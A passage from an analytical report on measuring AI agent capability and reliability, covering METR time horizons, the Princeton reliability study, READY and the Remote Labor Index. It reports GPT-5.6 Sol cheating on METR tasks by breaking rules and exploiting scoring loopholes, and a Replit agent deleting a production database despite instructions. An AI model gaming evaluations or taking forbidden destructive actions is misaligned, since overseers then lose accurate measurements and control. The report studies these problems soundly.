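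|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 6 months | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 7 months | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 10 months | 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 | at least 7 months | at least 9 months |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies by more than a factor of two across models, and Opus 4.5 has the largest. Its 50% horizon is double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is almost seven times as long as Opus 4.5's, though some of that increase may be due to changes METR made to its task suite between the two measurements. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, so the model's ratio could be higher than 5.2. A 50% horizon of 33 hours would give it the same ratio as Opus 4.5.

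Comparing the dates when models reached the same horizon at 50% and at 80% gives the lag without assuming a doubling time. GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about three hours on the current suite in August 2025, and Mythos Preview reached the same length at 80% in early 2026, seven or eight months later. The lag was longer for Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon in November 2025 was still below the 40 minutes that o1 had reached at 50% eleven months earlier. A range of 7 to 14 months covers these cases, and the single figure of 10 months from Opus 4.5 would have been too precise.

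Even after the lag has passed, an 80% success rate may not be enough. The table of curves gives no usable lag for work that needs a 99% success rate, because the starting horizon could be seconds or minutes.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, meaning that it broke the rules of a task or exploited a loophole in the scoring. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. The result depended on how METR counted those runs, as R&D World reports:

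| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

An invented example shows how relabelling a few runs can do this. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 8, cheats in 7 and fails in 5. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 62% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 75% if they count as successes. On a logistic curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, those rates imply 50% horizons of about 8, 36 and 105 hours. The last two come from extending the curve well past the longest tasks, where there are no data to constrain it.

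Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that leaving out the cheating runs discards data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. Leaving them out could also favour the model if it tends to cheat on tasks it would otherwise fail.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant to usable capability, since an employer who asked for working software would consider it a failure if the program passed the tests but didn't work. Latent capability could be higher, because a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly. Finding out would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

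### The trend and messier work

The case for extrapolating the trend is that it has lasted for years. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. On its tracker, METR reports no sign of a slowdown since then. The trends at 50% and 80% success have been similar over the whole series, though individual models depart from them.

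People who expected the trend to continue have also tended to predict too little progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came a few weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the estimate is noisy.

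The main objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged. Software can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human timings come from a small and biased sample.

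How these problems affect a forecast depends partly on whether the errors grow with task length. If the people METR hired took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Errors that grow with task length would also distort the doubling time, and this is hard to rule out because few of the longest tasks have measured times.

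METR concedes much of the objection. It says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In a later one, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result and not just whether it passed automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Task length doesn't predict success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

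METR defends the growth rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends at different levels, though the data for many of them were weaker than for software. If messiness divides every horizon by a constant factor, real work is some months behind the benchmark. A factor of ten would mean a delay of about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the factor is constant.

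OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the models.

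Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses these records and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark, by way of a general index of model capability, are 41 and 33 times as long. (Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on the benchmark itself, rather than 3 hours 06 minutes.)

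Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so an hour of work at OpenAI could correspond to many hours on METR's scale. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, or about two doublings.

The change over time is harder to dismiss. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon doubles from about four to eight as the curve becomes shallower.

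The 80% values in this calculation lie far outside the ranges OpenAI reported, and a change of one percentage point in the inputs can shift them by several minutes. But they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations implied. On this evidence, the assumption of equal growth rates is less accurate for real research than for METR's suite, and a lag of 7 to 14 months would be too short there. Anyone using a panel's forecast of the 80% horizon would have to allow for this difference too.

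METR has begun to add messier tasks to its tests. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful.

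## Repeated runs: the Princeton study of agent reliability

Suppose two agents each get 80 of a firm's 100 weekly tasks right. How much checking they need depends on which tasks they get wrong. The consistent agent always fails on the same 20, and the staff know which ones, so they don't need to check its work on the other 80. The erratic agent succeeds four times in five on every task, so somebody has to check all 100. One benchmark run gives both agents the same score, and METR's 80% horizon wouldn't distinguish them either.

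Running every task several times separates them, but it doesn't show whether anyone can predict which tasks the agent will fail. An agent could fail the same 20 tasks every week without the staff knowing what those tasks have in common. They would learn not to give it those tasks, but would still have to check its work on every new one.

The erratic agent's one advantage is that repetition can improve its results. If the tasks have yes-or-no answers and the runs are independent, taking the majority answer of three runs raises its success rate from 80% to 90%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 94%. Repetition doesn't help the consistent agent, because it gives the same wrong answers every time.

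### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass^k, which comes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the success rate on a given task and the runs are independent:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. It will more often than not fail at least once in eight runs. For the two agents with an 80% success rate, the results are:

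| Agent | One run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

The averaging has to come last. Calculating 0.8⁸ from the consistent agent's overall rate would also give 17%, but the correct figure is 80%.

In the chain of factors for the usable share, pass@k roughly estimates the share of tasks that are possible, and pass^k divided by pass@k estimates the share of those that are reliable. That ratio is 100% for the consistent agent and 17% for the erratic one. The ratio depends on k, so a forecaster should choose k to match the work. If an agent handles the same kind of refund eight times between inspections, k should be about eight.

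### Fifteen models and twelve measures

The most detailed study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra.

The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer. It also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. A τ-bench run counts as a success only if the database ends up in the correct state. The benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

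Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed on purpose at a rate of 20%. From all this they calculated twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
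|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure |
| | Action types | Similarity in the mix of actions |
| | Action order | Similarity in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the wording of instructions changes |
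| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successes from failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared error of stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. According to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a post by the software company causaLens about the preprint, accuracy on GAIA rose seven times as fast as reliability, by 0.21 a year compared with 0.03, on scales from 0 to 1.

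Those rates are out of date because the paper's final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, added newer models and repaired the GAIA tests. In the old setup, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They also failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing, so their results on those tasks looked perfectly consistent across runs for a reason unrelated to the model.

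Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded, especially on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

### What counts as consistent

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the difference between the two agents at the start, and the preprint calculated it wrongly. Four readers pointed this out, and the ICML version has a new formula, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded:

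outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs per task, the two versions give these scores:

| Successes out of five | Preprint | ICML version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the preprint, every task with mixed results scored zero, so the consistency measure was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. An agent that succeeded in four of the five runs on every task would score zero, no higher than an agent that succeeded at random half the time.

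The Princeton researchers attribute the mistake to using the wrong variance. The preprint used a formula meant for estimating the variance of a larger population, which for yes-or-no results always gave a value above the maximum they divided by. Changing the variance alone would not have fixed the score, because that maximum was the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate. The observed variance of yes-or-no results always equals that maximum, so tasks with both successes and failures would still have scored zero. The ICML formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

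*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range is now outdated, and scores on the current leaderboard run from 0.55 to 0.87.

The corrected measure gives high scores for consistent failure, so the least accurate agent on the leaderboard, which is right 16.7% of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The measure also comes out too high when there are few runs. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but a score calculated from five runs would average 0.49, because luck makes some tasks look more one-sided than they are.

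Five runs also give little information about rare failures. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs in 59% of such tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate on a task is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3,000.

An agent with perfect accuracy is automatically consistent, but a firm can tolerate unpredictable failures if they are rare enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put this threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would take agents to 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as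 hard as the last. If going from 90% to 99% takes two years, reaching 99.9% would then take about two more. Neither projection has been tested, and forecasts of unsupervised use depend heavily on which one is chosen.

### Knowing which results are wrong

A firm can check less of an agent's work only if it can tell which results are likely to be wrong. In the Princeton study, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check. The relevant measure for that is discrimination, the probability that a success gets a higher rating than a failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

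Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. Most models could still raise their accuracy somewhat on GAIA by withholding the answers they were least sure of. On τ-bench, despite the improvement, most would have done about as well withholding answers at random, although 26 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

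The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54. The agent with the highest overall reliability is 74.6% accurate but has a discrimination score of 0.75. A firm that can check only some of the results might well get more use out of the less accurate agent.

The agent gives these ratings after it finishes a task, so they can help a firm decide which results to check but not which tasks to assign. To decide which tasks to assign, the firm needs something it can see in the task itself, such as the currency of a quotation. Its records of past failures, sorted by type of task, may be more useful for this than anything the agent reports about itself.

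### One score from three dimensions

The study's overall reliability score is the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The score leaves out safety because an average could hide catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

A similar objection applies to the three dimensions that remain. If an agent approves a refund for one customer and refuses it to another with the same claim, its ability to recover from a server error is no compensation. Two agents on the leaderboard both have an overall score of 0.76:

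| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Agent B | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

A firm that sends doubtful results to a reviewer should prefer agent B. Agent A handles broken tools and reworded requests better, but it fails at nearly three quarters of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that different uses call for different weights, and suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves the pilot stage. Minimum levels suit most deployments better than an average, which lets a high score on one measure offset a dangerously low score on another. Organisations can also drop measures that don't matter for their use. An auditor might care whether the agent looked up the price before the tax rate, but few people who want a correct quotation would.

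The overall reliability score is also less separate from accuracy than intended. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more predictable if it got more tasks right. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Predictability accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents. The study's conclusion still holds, and may be understated, since part of the small gain in reliability probably comes from counting accuracy a second time.

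The study does not establish whether the scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues match three well-known incidents to measures that could have given a warning, but they made these matches in hindsight. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A proper test would score agents before deployment and then count their failures in use.

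### A firm's own mix of tasks

Even a perfectly measured success rate applies only to the benchmark's mix of tasks. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models a firm whose mix differs. AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, so the firm gets a lower success rate than the benchmark when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. A firm that knows its own mix can therefore predict the gap.

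Take an invented benchmark in which half the tasks are simple enquiries and half are refunds. System X gets 95% of the enquiries right and 65% of the refunds, for an average of 80%. System Y gets 80% and 78%, for an average of 79%. Two firms with different mixes would see these success rates:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (half refunds) | 80% | 79% |
| Firm with 10% refunds | 92% | 80% |
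| Firm with 90% refunds | 68% | 78% |

The firm that mostly handles refunds would lose ten percentage points by choosing the system with the better benchmark score. With system X, the firm would fall 12 points short of the benchmark, which is its extra share of refunds (40 points) multiplied by the difference in failure rates (30 points).

The same arithmetic affects which improvements are worth paying for. If a developer raises system X's success rate on refunds by ten points, the benchmark average rises by five, but the refund-heavy firm gains nine points and the other firm only one. Gans argues that better information about a firm's workflow directs investment towards targeted fixes like this, whose value does not show in a public benchmark. He recommends that providers publish results by task category so that each buyer can apply its own weights.

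Reweighting works only if the published categories capture the differences that affect the agent's performance. If the firm's refunds mostly involve several currencies and the benchmark's don't, a figure of 65% for "refunds" will still be too optimistic. The mix of cases can also change after deployment, for instance if staff keep the hard ones for themselves.

### Qualifying an agent for one workflow

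Instead of adjusting a public benchmark, firms can test the agent on their own work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses. READY tests the agent together with the people who check its work, to find the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target.

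The organisation first defines what counts as success, which can include following the required steps as well as reaching the right answer. It then runs the agent on a representative set of cases. It uses some of them to choose a rule for when a person should step in, such as "review every result with a confidence below 85%", and tests the rule on the remaining cases without changing it. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is at or above the target. For example, to meet a 76% target with 300 test cases, the agent would have to succeed on roughly 80% of them.

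When people review finished results, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of results accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the success rate of the cases that go to a reviewer. Suppose the target is 95% and reviewers get 98% of their cases right. The erratic agent from the start needs review on 83% of its results, because its failures could be anywhere. The consistent agent needs it on only 15%, provided that the reviews all go to tasks it is known to fail. (These are averages, without the extra margin for statistical uncertainty.)

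Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure with 16 agent systems on 750 cases from a clinical audit. One scenario asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the evidence in the patient's record, apply the clinical standard and report its confidence. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone but needed quite different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%:

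| | Accuracy alone | Share of cases needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

Over 1,000 audits, choosing Sonnet 5 would save clinicians 96 reviews, about a quarter of the total. The money saved depends on the price of each review. Some of the difference may be noise, because models' confidence scores are often round numbers, so moving the threshold by one step can add or remove many reviews at once.

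A target of 76% is low for clinical work, and reaching it still took a lot of reviewing. If reviewers never made a mistake, sending them a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise average accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The much higher share in the test therefore depends on the margin for statistical uncertainty and the reviewers' accuracy. An organisation that hasn't measured its reviewers' success rate has to assume one. READY can then calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which the agent would still qualify, which the organisation can check in a pilot.

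A qualification covers one agent, one workflow and one rule for review. READY doesn't count five runs of the same case as five cases, since repeating a case reveals nothing about other patients. If the agent fails the final test, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases, but must use new ones. It also needs new cases if its mix of work changes.

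## Paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that freelancers have already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects, such as animating an advertisement or turning a client's sketches into a floor plan. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

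An automation rate measures usable capability more closely than most benchmark scores do, because a person has judged whether a client would accept the work. But the rate covers only these 240 projects, and a different selection would have given a very different number.

### What counts as a finished project

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use some they found online. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

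For each project, three judges compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges must forgive similar flaws in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

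The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed, then looked for wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 and found none. A sample that small can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of 5.8%. At that rate, the best score in October 2025 should have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

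Most of the early failures were clear. Judges found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data collection.

The completed projects were also cheaper than average. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, out of $143,991 for the whole set. That is 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.

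### The record since October 2025

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the index, almost twice as much as any other model. A later version, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% on the 10 November leaderboard, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

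| Model | Results from | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 16% to 26% |
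| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | 17% to 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals. Those in the table treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work. For Fable 5, the standard error is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or 2.4 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better for low percentages than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives a range of about 12% to 21%. (Scale Labs describes the scored set as 230 private projects, but GPT-5.5's unrounded score of 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240 and doesn't match any whole number out of 230.)

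These intervals are for a single model's score. Comparisons between models are often more precise, because every model attempts the same projects. For example, the intervals for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap, but equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 20 only about one time in forty, even if the two had no successes in common. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which is too small a difference to show which model is better.

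The first reports, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, so 16.1% represents 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The final count of 38 successes, or 15.8%, suggests that it passed three of them. All three scores are well within the sampling range, so the correction makes no practical difference to a forecast.

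The newest result makes a much larger difference. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety now says the score doubles every three months. That fits the first and last scores, since going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes four doublings and the Index is just over a year old. Another doubling would bring the score to 83% in February 2027, and one more would push it past 100%, which is impossible. A forecaster could instead extend the odds of success, which rose from 6:234 in October 2025 to 99:141 in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that pace the score would be about 61% in February and a little under 80% in May.

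Both projections depend heavily on Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, within sampling error of Fable 5's result, and Fable 5.2 then more than doubled that score. Without Fable 5.2, the November record would be 21.3% and the doubling time would be about four months. The projections also don't account for which projects are left. If the remaining ones mostly need skills that agents lack, progress could slow well before 80%.

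Published figures can also be out of date. In mid-November, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still described scores as in the low single digits.

### Changes in the test setup

Only part of the rise comes from better models, because the agents also got more time, better tools and larger budgets:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | One hour by default | 24 hours |
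| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Harness | Scale AI's own, or the open-source OpenHands | Claude Code or Codex, with a tool for operating a desktop |
| Software | Little of what the projects needed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before delivery | None by a separate agent | A critic agent sends work back for revision |

The agents in July could also use a powerful graphics processor for rendering and simulation. The higher spending limit would probably have achieved little by itself in 2025, when the average deliverable cost only $2.34 to produce. The worker-critic loop made a larger budget more useful. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a second agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and asks for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful but hasn't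 quantified the improvement.

Running an older model on the July setup would be the simplest way to separate the two effects, but the leaderboard lists no such run. In their February review, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents. It still scored only 3.75%. More time and software therefore did little for the models of late 2025, although a more capable model might have made better use of them.

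GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the full July setup, including the critic, and scored 6.3% and 8.3%, so the setup alone can't explain Fable 5's 15.8%. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, which is more than half of the rise since October 2025. The main difference between their setups was Fable 5's larger budget, which the Center set because Fable 5's tokens cost more. The other 5.8 points came from both better models and a better setup, in unknown proportions.

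Agents in the November results still had up to 24 hours and a budget for each project, so the change from July to November is probably a fairer comparison of models than the change from October to July, although the exact budgets and harnesses are not public. Customers can buy much of the July setup, since Claude Code and Codex are commercial products, and a firm could build its own critic, so the improvement from that setup counts towards usable capability. However, a better harness may provide a large gain only once, and a forecast based on the trend assumes that gains of the same size will continue.

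### Automated grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it. It built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then used the same judge on two newer models:

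| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The automated judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and people passed 15, so at most about a third of the work the judge accepted was acceptable to people. The judge's pass rate had matched people's on older models, but this was weaker evidence than it looked, because the Center had chosen the threshold to produce the match. Similar pass rates also don't show that the judge and people passed the same projects.

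GPT-5.5's work on an apartment renovation shows how the judge could be fooled. The client wanted a realistic picture of the redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open and examine the 3D model to notice this, and operating professional software is one of the things that agents do worst. Older models' failures were often visible at a glance, but more failures look like finished work as models improve.

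The worker-critic loop may have added to the problem. It makes an agent revise its work until another AI system approves, which should remove the faults that AI systems detect and leave the ones they miss. An automated judge that misses the same faults would then score the work too high. The Center doesn't test this explanation, but it would apply to any benchmark where AI systems both help revise the work and grade it.

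The automated judge nevertheless ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is possible because better models produce more work that is acceptable and more that is nearly acceptable, so both correct and mistaken passes increase with quality. The judge's estimates of the gaps between models were unreliable. People passed a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the automated judge passed only 5% more.

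A forecast based on automated grades could therefore be right about which model leads and still be badly wrong about levels and growth. From the older models to Opus 4.8, the human score rose about 2.5-fold, while the automated score rose about sixfold. The doubling time estimated from the automated score would have been about half as long as the one estimated from the human score. Dividing new scores by a fixed correction factor wouldn't have fixed this, because the factor needed rose from 1 to between 2 and 3 in a single generation of models.

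People could save some labour without accepting these errors by checking everything the automated judge passes and a random sample of what it rejects. For GPT-5.5, they would check 43 passes and perhaps 50 rejections instead of all 240 projects. They would need a new sample for each model to find out how the judge's errors have changed.

### Success and human working time

METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Index stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Current agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

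Each model had only 15 to 38 successes in July, so the figures for each project length are rough, and a gentle decline could go unnoticed. But a decline as steep as METR's would be hard to miss. On the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the odds of success are about 14 times lower for a 100-hour task than for a one-hour task.

METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, about 12 hours, is slightly longer than the median project in the Index. A forecaster who converted that horizon directly into a pass rate would therefore predict success on roughly half of the projects. Opus 4.6 passed 4% of them, and even the lower end of METR's interval would give a prediction far too high.

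This means that a forecast for mixed remote work can't take a growing time horizon and count how many projects are short enough, though it doesn't undermine time horizons for software, where length predicts success reasonably well. A forecast by type of work is more promising, because a firm can usually see in advance whether a project is a logo or a set of matching architectural drawings. According to Welingelichte Kringen's summary of Scale AI's account, agents do best on audio, images, reports and data collection, and have the most trouble when many files have to be consistent with each other. A firm that had a success rate for each type of work could weight those rates by its own mix of work, as Gans recommends.

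### Why three benchmarks gave 4%, 30% and 74%

Two other benchmarks try to measure economically valuable work, and in February 2026 their best scores were far from the Index's. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers tasks in 44 occupations. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compare all three:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
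|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder for models | Written by professionals |
| Typical output | Video, audio, images, 3D models | Text answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Files provided | Only the necessary ones | Necessary files among irrelevant ones | Only the necessary ones |
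| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | An AI system checks it against a rubric | People compare it with a professional's work |

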